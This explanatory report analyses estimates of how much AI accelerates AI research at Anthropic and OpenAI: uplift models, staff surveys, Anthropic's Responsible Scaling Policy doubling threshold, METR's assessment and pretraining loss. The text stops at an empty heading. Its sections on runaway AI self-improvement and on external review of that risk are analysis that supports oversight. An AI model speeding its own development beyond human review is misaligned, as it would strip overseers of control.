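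Anthropic did check for bias in another measurement that used a model as judge. It collected 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had various Claude models suggest a next step based on the work up to that point. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 51 percent of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64 percent. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments in which the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. This makes it unlikely that the judge simply favours other Claude models, but it does not show how often human experts would agree with the judge.

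AI's contribution is harder to judge when the rater has to imagine the same work done without it. METR (2026) had a model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Dividing those estimates by the time people actually spent gave time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times across the seven people. With a range that wide, a company's average could depend heavily on whose sessions the rater reads.

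Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, the uplift also depends on how Claude was used. If Claude took over 26 percent of a fixed amount of work and the staff did the rest at their old speed, they would finish in 74 percent of the time, an uplift of 1.35. The uplift would be lower if Claude mostly did extra work that nobody would otherwise have done, and higher if it also helped with the work that people led.

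An outsider could audit the index by drawing a random sample of the rated work and asking the employees involved who led it, but this would require access. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor these metrics, which would move the index from "reported only" to "checkable with access".

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In its September report, OpenAI concluded from its own measurements that it had reached the goal, and that it was making strong progress toward the automated researcher it plans for March 2028.

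Fortune (2026) described the report as an "unusually granular picture" of automation inside a leading AI company. Until June, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000 worth.

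These figures measure use, so an agent that spends an hour repeating a failed approach adds as much running time as one that spends it finding a bug. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 to 1 can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6 to 1, and doesn't show that OpenAI was behind. OpenAI counted most, though not all, of the agent use in its research organisation, while Wilmers and colleagues counted interactive agents across a whole company. They also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, which limits how much such hours can achieve.

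Other evidence in the report measures results more directly. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks of different lengths, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are shorter than the few-day tasks in the definition of an intern. The classifier also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the published rates are too high if agents fail more often on those.

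OpenAI sorted the agents' output by research activity, using a list developed by Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to pursue to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text. This suggests that people still do most of the planning, although volume of text is a poor measure because a one-page plan that redirects a team for a month may take hundreds of pages of code to carry out.

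The most persuasive evidence may be a drop in requests for technical help. OpenAI's researchers post these requests in an internal channel, and they posted fewer as they turned to agents. One team stopped holding its help sessions. These records don't rely on anyone estimating a productivity gain or grading an agent's work, so wishful thinking is less likely to distort them, but they concern only one bottleneck. OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company had acquired much more computing power since 2025, so AI was not the only possible cause. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep pace with these metrics.

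The report can therefore support the claim that agents do a large and growing amount of work at OpenAI. Whether they count as interns depends on how reliably they must succeed and how much help they may receive. OpenAI's definition specifies neither, so even an inspector with full access would have to add a standard to answer the question.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implied about uplift. He treated research as a combination of code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In his simplest model, research output is

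*Y* = *q*^*β* × *o*^(1 − *β*),

where *q* is the quantity of code, *o* is the quantity of other work, and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Suppose *o* stays the same while *q* grows by a factor of *M*. Output then grows by *M*^*β*. With *M* = 8 and half of researchers' time spent coding, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. The elasticity measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Because that value is an assumption, Kwa also tried a more general model that allows other values.

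Changing the elasticity of substitution between code and other work barely changes the uplift. If code is a poor substitute, researchers who get faster at coding move their time to other work. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The time freed for other work gives an uplift of 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding. Eight times as much code then requires each hour of coding to be only about five times as productive, and the uplift is 2.9.

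The stability is a coincidence of the number 8, which happens to lie close to the value (about 7.4) at which the elasticity matters least. It disappears when the same equations are applied to the 45-fold increase in the October filing:

| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | Uplift if code substitutes poorly (elasticity 0.5) | Uplift in the simple model (elasticity 1) | Uplift if code substitutes well (elasticity 2) |
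|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.75 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 45 times | 3.7 | 6.7 | 12.2 |

Both ends of the lower row are hard to believe, because researchers would spend about 4 percent of their time coding at 3.7 and about 96 percent at 12.2. So if Anthropic published how its researchers divide their time, an outsider could narrow the range considerably. Kwa suggested measuring this to refine his estimate.

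A stronger objection is that AI may use more lines of code than a person to do the same thing. In a METR trial from 2025, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the true factor at Anthropic were 1.83, roughly the middle of that range, the eightfold increase would shrink to 4.4. Kwa applied this adjustment to a version of his model in which AI helps less with important code, and got an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Anthropic's output was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code, and it has more than tripled since without the models becoming much wordier.

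People also use AI to write code that was not worth writing by hand. Kwa's colleagues, for example, had built a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and had redone a project's entire statistical method for a single check. His model allows for some of this, but it assumes that researchers divide their time to best advance their research, and some may generate code because it is fun. If AI used 1.5 times as many lines for the same work and half of the code were nearly worthless, the eightfold increase would be equivalent to 2.7 times as much code and an uplift of only 1.6. Anthropic also sells software, so part of the extra code may have improved its products rather than its research.

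Kwa's central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though he emphasised that others at METR disagreed. His argument is strong evidence that AI was substantially helping Anthropic's researchers by mid-2026. But it doesn't firmly establish a factor of two, because the discount for wordy and unnecessary code is about as large as the margin.

### From uplift to pace

A threshold defined by the pace of progress requires a further conversion, from uplift to pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) did the reverse and asked how much uplift would double the overall pace of progress. METR had just reported such a doubling at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

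Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods, which have the same effect as extra computing power. If training compute grows at rate *c* and better methods add growth at rate *s*, overall progress is *s* + *c*. For overall progress to double while *c* stays the same, methods must improve at a rate of 2(*s* + *c*) − *c*, or 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times the old rate. That factor is 2.5 if methods supplied two-thirds of earlier progress and 3 if they supplied half. Cotra also arrives at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

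Discovering better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power, discovering methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, discoveries get harder. At the old pace, hiring and new chips increased research effort just fast enough to compensate. At a faster pace, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner while hiring continues at roughly the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra estimates that after several months the uplift needed may be about tenfold, though she regards the number as very uncertain. By tenfold she means as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. Ten times as many researchers would achieve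 less, because they would have to coordinate.

Other estimates of the uplift needed to double progress differ widely:

- Kwa puts it at about 3.5, counting only research and leaving out the growth of training compute.
- Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, calculates about 5.3. He gives labour slightly more weight than experiment compute, assumes that methods supply two-thirds of progress, and leaves out the rising difficulty of discoveries.
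- The AI Futures Project's model implies about 8, as Greenblatt understands it.
- Anthropic estimated in April that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. If that meant ten times the fourfold uplift its staff had reported, the answer is 40.

If staff reported an eightfold uplift, progress would thus have more than doubled under Greenblatt's assumptions but fallen far short of doubling under Anthropic's. Greenblatt considers Anthropic's figure of 40 far too high and wants the company either to publish its reasoning or to let outsiders review it privately. A more accurate measurement of uplift would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about how research works.

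An outsider can also combine these steps to estimate overall progress from code output. Under Kwa's simple model, if labour and experiments have equal weight and methods supply two-thirds of progress, eight times the code implies an uplift of 2.8, methods that improve 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. Forty-five times the code implies an uplift of 6.7 and overall progress about 2.1 times as fast. The full range of elasticities in the table widens the second result to between 1.6 and 2.7. If half the new code is padding, the simple model gives 1.8 instead of 2.1. So an outsider who knew only the code figures could conclude that Anthropic's research had probably sped up, but could not tell whether its speed had doubled, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder.

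### Asking the staff

A 2025 trial by METR gave reason to distrust surveys that ask a company's researchers how much AI helps them, even though such surveys seem to avoid this chain of assumptions. The trial randomly assigned the tasks of 16 open-source developers to either allow or forbid AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had actually made them about 20 percent slower.

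That result came from the tools of early 2025 and no longer describes how AI affects programmers' work. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI (METR 2026). Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so METR regards its newer estimate as a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds developers up. The 2025 result is still evidence that people can misjudge AI's effect on their speed by a wide margin, and even mistake a slowdown for a speedup. The experiments that could correct such errors become harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

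People may also report how much faster they work with AI when the question that matters is how much more value they produce. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. For example, someone might build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the project may hardly have needed one. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

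In February, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR reviewed it in May and found that the survey provided little evidence, because too few people took part, the possible answers were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The survey itself was not public, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted, so a reader who saw only Anthropic's summary could not have found the miscounted response.

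Such errors matter in small samples. According to Todd, Anthropic later asked 18 researchers whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague, and one thought it could. If one more had agreed, the share would have doubled.

The fourfold figure came from a larger poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams. Greenblatt points out that "four times as productive" has several meanings. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI is as valuable as having four times as many employees, or as having the same employees do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Only the last meaning fits directly into the calculations of pace, and it is the most demanding. Greenblatt calculates that, on that reading, progress would already have been about 1.75 times as fast. He thought this very unlikely,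 put the true uplift at about 1.55, and believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

In June, Anthropic said the poll had asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the unnecessary dashboards. It also expected the true uplift to be somewhat below four, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate it. Greenblatt's guess still differs from the poll result by a factor of more than two, although both concern the same model and company that spring.

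By the autumn, Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of about twelvefold from internal models. Cotra cites these reports, which she calls informal, and notes that they closely match the tenfold uplift she had calculated. The agreement is some evidence for both numbers, since she derived hers from a measured change in pace and the staff were describing their own work. But her estimate could easily have come out at five or twenty, and very different sets of answers can produce a poll result of twelve. If nine people answer 3 and one answers 93, for example, the average is 12 and the median is 3.

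Better surveys are possible and would cost less than experiments. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and prioritizing answers from managers or productivity researchers over those from individual employees. Greenblatt would prefer that an outside group interview people who understand exactly which kind of uplift the question means, using the same method at every company. The answers would still be opinions, but outsiders would know what the company had asked and how many people had answered, and could compare results across companies.

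## Anthropic's doubling threshold and METR's inspection of it

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the company's overall pace of progress as the sign that AI is dramatically accelerating AI research. Code counts and staff surveys suggested that Anthropic's research had sped up, but they could not show whether the pace had doubled. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal records that bear on the question. Over the same months, the company changed its public answer from "not yet" to yes.

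### The wording of July 2026

The threshold appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. It covers AI that could do, or "dramatically accelerate", the work of a large and excellent research team in a field where fast progress might endanger international security. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons and AI as examples of such fields, but for now it evaluates only AI research. The company can reach the threshold in two ways, by replacement or by doubling.

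Replacement is about ability. Anthropic would have to determine that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. That is generous on price, since Google's automation level asks for roughly equal cost, but it covers the whole research staff at once. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, so replacement was probably still some way off. The dispute in 2026 was about doubling, which has several conditions:

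| Condition | Anthropic's words | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" | One year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline |
| Evidence | "observe or expect" | Anthropic has measured the doubling or foresees it |
| Baseline | The rate Anthropic would expect, and "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has observed, without significant help from AI | The pace is double both rates; "extended" means at least three generations of models |
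| Cause | "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to" automated research or engineering | Staff numbers, computing power or general productivity do not explain it instead |
| Direction | The trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" | If the trend continues, progress speeds up further |

Anthropic gives an example in a footnote, in which computing power for training triples in a year and better methods triple what each unit of it achieves, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two such years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic had clarified the definition in April after readers questioned the earlier language, and it now notes that doubling researchers' productivity is a different and lower threshold.

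Some of these terms are loose. Anthropic puts no time limit on "expect", so a doubling it foresees for 2028 would apparently count, just as one it foresees for next month would. Its condition about cause is also weaker than those of OpenAI and Google, which count a speed-up only if AI caused it. Anthropic requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up. An investigator can confirm that without working out AI's exact contribution, but ruling it out is much harder because most explanations of faster progress leave AI some plausible role.

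Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold, and meeting it does not automatically stop development. If the company has a clear lead over competitors, it promises to delay its models until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control. Otherwise, it plans measures such as keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. If a model meets the threshold, Anthropic must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers that model.

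### From August to November

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. METR (2026) criticised the February report partly because its argument left out the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The doubling route covers that case, and Anthropic addressed it in its next report, on August 14. The report covered models in use on July 15, thirty days earlier, the longest gap the policy allows.

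In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the claim to investors the same day. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was noticeably less confident in that rating than in February because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

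METR read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

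Although 1.97 is less than 2, nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within two percent, and the interval around METR's own later estimate was more than one unit wide. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and this seems right. Someone who read the public sentence in August would have concluded that Anthropic was below its threshold, when the company privately thought it might already be above it.

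In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk. METR also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers leaned toward thinking they had not. So METR and Anthropic were close on the number but differed over how to describe one so near the threshold.

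By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed documents with the US securities regulator on October 26, November 2 and November 10, and its statement about the threshold changed over those two weeks. The November 2 filing, as quoted by Cotra, said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's findings came out three days later. On November 6, Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted text.

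On November 10 Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not itself met the threshold, according to the system card, the safety document that accompanied the model.

The two statements are compatible because of the word "expect". If the policy had required a measured doubling, Anthropic could have kept saying that the threshold had not been met. Declaring early is useful, since OpenAI's lagging indicator shows how much progress a company can make while it waits for proof. But outsiders cannot inspect an expectation, and those without access can only wait to see whether later models improve as fast as Anthropic foresaw. Until then, the claim is reported only.

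The public also learned late. Anthropic's announcement came almost four months after July 15, the date by which METR thinks the crossing may already have happened. If the pace had doubled, that was enough time for nearly eight months of progress at the old rate.

### METR's estimate

METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment, working from internal benchmark scores, training data and interviews with staff. Its main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

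| Basis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including evidence that Anthropic redacted | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. Brinsa explains that the interval around this figure covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

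METR also tried different assumptions about how difficulty varies from task to task, which moved the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone are not enough to tell a slight speed-up from a near-tripling. Preferring 1.9 requires some other reason, such as a view about which assumptions are more realistic.

METR gave two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look steeper than it was and undermine the 1.9. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the models METR added would be misleading, which would support the 1.9.

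The overall judgement of "about 2" is the view of most, but not all, of the METR staff who did the work, and it draws on internal evidence that the public cannot see. It also applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Retellings tend to omit this limit. AP (2026), for example, reported only that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. If models have improved less at open-ended work, such as choosing what to study next, "aggregate capabilities" in the policy's sense may have advanced more slowly than the index.

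The measurements therefore do not confirm that the threshold was crossed. The threshold of 2 lies inside the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, just above the central estimate of 1.9. Taken at face value, the main analysis implies that the chance of a doubling is a little under one half. Giving weight to the 1.4 figure would lower that chance, while METR's staff, who have seen the redacted evidence, apparently put it somewhat higher than the main analysis implies.

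One reason to take METR's judgement seriously is that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How the baseline and unreleased models change the answer

An acceleration factor depends on which two periods an analyst compares. Suppose Larch, the invented company, produces a new best model every six months. The first six models are public, and the last is used only inside the company.

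| Month | Index score | Available to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 6 | 109 | Yes |
| 12 | 118 | Yes |
| 18 | 121 | Yes |
| 24 | 124 | Yes |
| 30 | 133 | Yes |
| 36 | 148 | No |

Larch gained 18 points in its first year, 6 in its second and 24 in its third. Over the first two years together, it averaged 12 points a year. The public can see only half of the third year, in which Larch gained 9 points, a rate of 18 a year. Dividing the recent rate by each possible baseline gives six different answers:

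| Baseline | Factor from public models | Factor with the unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of years one and two (12 points a year) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Year one only (18 points a year) | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Year two only (6 points a year) | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Two analysts can correctly calculate different accelerations from the same scores. One who compares the latest year with the previous one will report a fourfold acceleration, while one who compares it with Larch's best earlier year will find that progress sped up by only a third.

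Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest extended progress, which favours the more demanding baseline. Larch's first year includes three models, so it would arguably qualify as "extended", and Larch has not doubled its pace relative to that year. METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Brinsa reports that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. If progress across any three consecutive generations before then was faster than the nineteen-month average, the factor that matters for the policy is below 1.9.

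The same baseline could also be too fast. Under the policy, the baseline should be progress without significant help from AI, but Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, a little over halfway through METR's baseline period. If AI was already speeding up the company's research in summer 2025, an AI-free baseline would be slower and the true factor would be higher. Measuring from an earlier period would reduce the problem, but Anthropic had fewer models then, and those models predate the training methods of 2025.

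Larch's staff can also use their unreleased model to check whether the latest public gain was a one-time jump. The model at month 30 scored 9 points higher than its predecessor, while the average trend of 12 points a year would have added 6. The extra 3 points could be the start of a faster trend, or equally a one-time jump, for example because Larch trained a much larger model than usual. If it was a one-time jump followed by ordinary progress, the next model should score about 139. Larch's staff know that it scored 148, so they can rule out that explanation, but the public can't do so until the model is released.

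### What public models alone would have shown

The same question applied to Anthropic's real record. Its large Mythos models scored well above earlier models, and anyone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once at Mythos, then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz never found this convincing but considers it a valid reading of the public data. He thinks the newer internal models that METR included rule it out. Including them also raised the estimate to about 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had given in the system card for one of its smaller Haiku models.

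The internal scores do not rule out a jump together with a smaller change in slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, redraws METR's chart in several ways, including with public models only. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data well. If that fit is right, Anthropic's pace of progress had increased permanently but had not doubled.

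The chart also suggests that some internal models are much more informative than others. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent trend of about 29 points a year. Distinguishing a lasting trend from a jump requires data on the newest internal models, which have no public counterpart yet.

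Outsiders could still have noticed a change. After METR's report, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts begun that year, that Anthropic's break in late 2025 is visible in Epoch AI's ordinary index, even without internal models. The slope roughly doubled there too, although the data are sparse and noisy.

In the summer of 2026, public evidence could have supported a claim that Anthropic was improving its models perhaps 1.6 to 2 times as fast as before. Other public measures, such as METR's time horizons, gave less sign of a change. A careful outsider would have had good reason to suspect that Anthropic had crossed the doubling threshold, but could not have said with any confidence whether the pace had doubled or whether it would last.

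### How much of the speed-up AI caused

Enough test scores could in principle show how fast Anthropic's models improved, but METR's estimate of the cause is subjective. METR attributes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, to AI, and calls this estimate substantially uncertain.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) combined the two figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI by itself was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, and shortened their forecasts as a result. Their figure follows if the causes multiply. If AI makes progress 1.74 times as fast and everything else makes it 1.15 times as fast, the total is a factor of 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). If the causes add instead, AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, which gives a factor of 1.8.

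Neither 1.74 nor 1.8 is a doubling, but whether that matters depends on how one reads the baseline. Anthropic compares its pace with "the rate we'd expect" without significant AI contributions. If that rate is the old trend carried forward, METR's central figure of about 2 is right at the threshold. If it is the rate Anthropic would achieve today with its present staff and chips but without AI's help, the pace is only about 1.7 times the baseline and falls short. Benzinga described the August claim in the second way. But that reading already excludes causes other than AI, which makes the separate condition about cause largely redundant. The text supports either reading, so two careful auditors with identical data could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

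METR was most confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This rules out the most obvious alternative explanation for a company that was buying chips as fast as Anthropic.

In interviews, Anthropic staff did not agree on how much AI was contributing to faster progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. This is direct evidence of one way AI could speed up progress. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the policy explicitly excludes progress caused by headcount. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder whose duties include interpreting the policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly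 how much.

Computing power for experiments is a separate matter from computing power for training, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it deserves much of the credit. If AI lets researchers test several times as many ideas, a sensible company will also give them more chips to run the tests on. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

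*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is computing power for experiments. Suppose software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. If AI did this through labour alone, it would have to multiply *L* by 5.3. If *C* grew in step with *L*, each would have to grow only 2.5 times, and labour would account for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55 percent of METR's 80 percent leaves AI with 44 percent of the total. Tadepalli also arrives at a share below one half, and maintains that the result does not depend on this particular formula.

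The argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, so a record of how much computing power the company gave to experiments would be a good test of it. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them worth buying, AI also deserves part of the credit for their effect.

The choice of share makes a large difference to how much AI contributed:

| Overall pace compared with the baseline | Speed-up from AI if its share is 80% | Speed-up from AI if its share is 44% |
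|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

The six results range from an effect that few people would notice to one well past a doubling, yet each is consistent with a pace that METR would not find surprising, combined with one of the two views of the cause. Even so, a 44 percent share would probably satisfy Anthropic's condition that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part, so Tadepalli's argument matters more for forecasts than for whether Anthropic met its threshold.

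nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation that would do more damage. The doubling of pace that came with reasoning models in 2024, and with the reinforcement learning behind them, was mainly OpenAI's. Nobody credited that doubling to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such break in 2024. Perhaps, then, its break in late 2025 was the same change in training methods, arriving a year later. In the public index, the leading models have not doubled their pace twice, to four times the original rate. Each of the two companies has sped up once.

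METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. But it claims that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. This can happen even if the overall pace stays the same, because the gains from a new training method may fade while AI's help grows. However, OpenAI's models kept improving at their new, faster rate after 2024 without much help from AI, so a sustained fast pace is poor evidence that AI has become the main cause. METR had other reasons for its view, but Anthropic redacted them, as Cotra notes, so outsiders cannot check whether they answer the comparison with OpenAI.

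Further acceleration would help distinguish the explanations. A one-time change in training methods should put Anthropic's progress on a steeper straight line, while a strengthening feedback loop should bend the line upward again. The policy accounts for this by including the question of whether the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration. About a year of data since the break is too little to show a second bend.

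Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that people who doubt AI's role because of these alternatives should think the last stage of the feedback loop is stronger. He describes the loop in three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If AI did not supply much of the extra effort at Anthropic, as doubts about the first stage imply, then each unit of effort must have brought more improvement than before. In the simple model of compounding acceleration, that means a higher value of *r*, the number on which a self-sustaining loop depends.

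Davidson's inference depends on progress remaining easier. He cites reinforcement learning as an example of what made it easier. If reinforcement learning offered many improvements but companies are now using them up, *r* could fall again before AI can do all the research. He also considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow the loop later, though it has not yet.

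## OpenAI's published record of training loss

METR needed inside access to Anthropic to measure how fast its models were improving, but OpenAI published its own record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), released on November 22, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from pretraining and that later methods mainly harness it. If so, such a record shows a company's progress before reinforcement learning and long before release.

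### How to calculate loss

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Its loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the words that actually came next. For a text with *N* words to predict,

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*),

where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first of those words, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Perplexity is *e*^*L*.

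Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that two models see the first word and have to predict the other three in turn:

| Next word | Probability from model A | −ln *p* | Probability from model B | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 5% | 3.00 | 10% | 2.30 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
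| chocolate | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| Average (loss) | | 2.00 | | 1.54 |
| Perplexity | | 7.4 | | 4.6 |

On average, Model A is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely words. Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers test them on text outside their training data. OpenAI reports the loss itself, also called log-perplexity.

### What scaling laws predict

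Loss falls in a regular way as companies train models with more computing power. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 paper that made these regularities, called scaling laws, widely known. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *C* is training compute, *A* and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models, and *E* is a floor. The floor exists because no model can predict everything in a text, such as the name a programmer happens to choose for a variable. Estimates that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 imply an *α* of about 0.15, so ten times the compute removes roughly 30 percent of the loss above the floor.

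Suppose the floor is 0.5 and a model has a loss of 0.90. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 0.78, another tenfold increase lowers it to 0.70, and a third lowers it to 0.64. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less. A company that multiplies its compute by the same factor every year should therefore see its loss fall by less each year.

If the loss falls faster instead, either the company increased its compute unusually quickly or better methods or data let it achieve more with each unit of compute. Researchers often express the latter gains as effective compute, the amount of compute that would have produced the same loss with the old methods. A faster fall is relevant to self-improvement because AI may have found the better methods, although people may equally have done so.

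### What the curve shows

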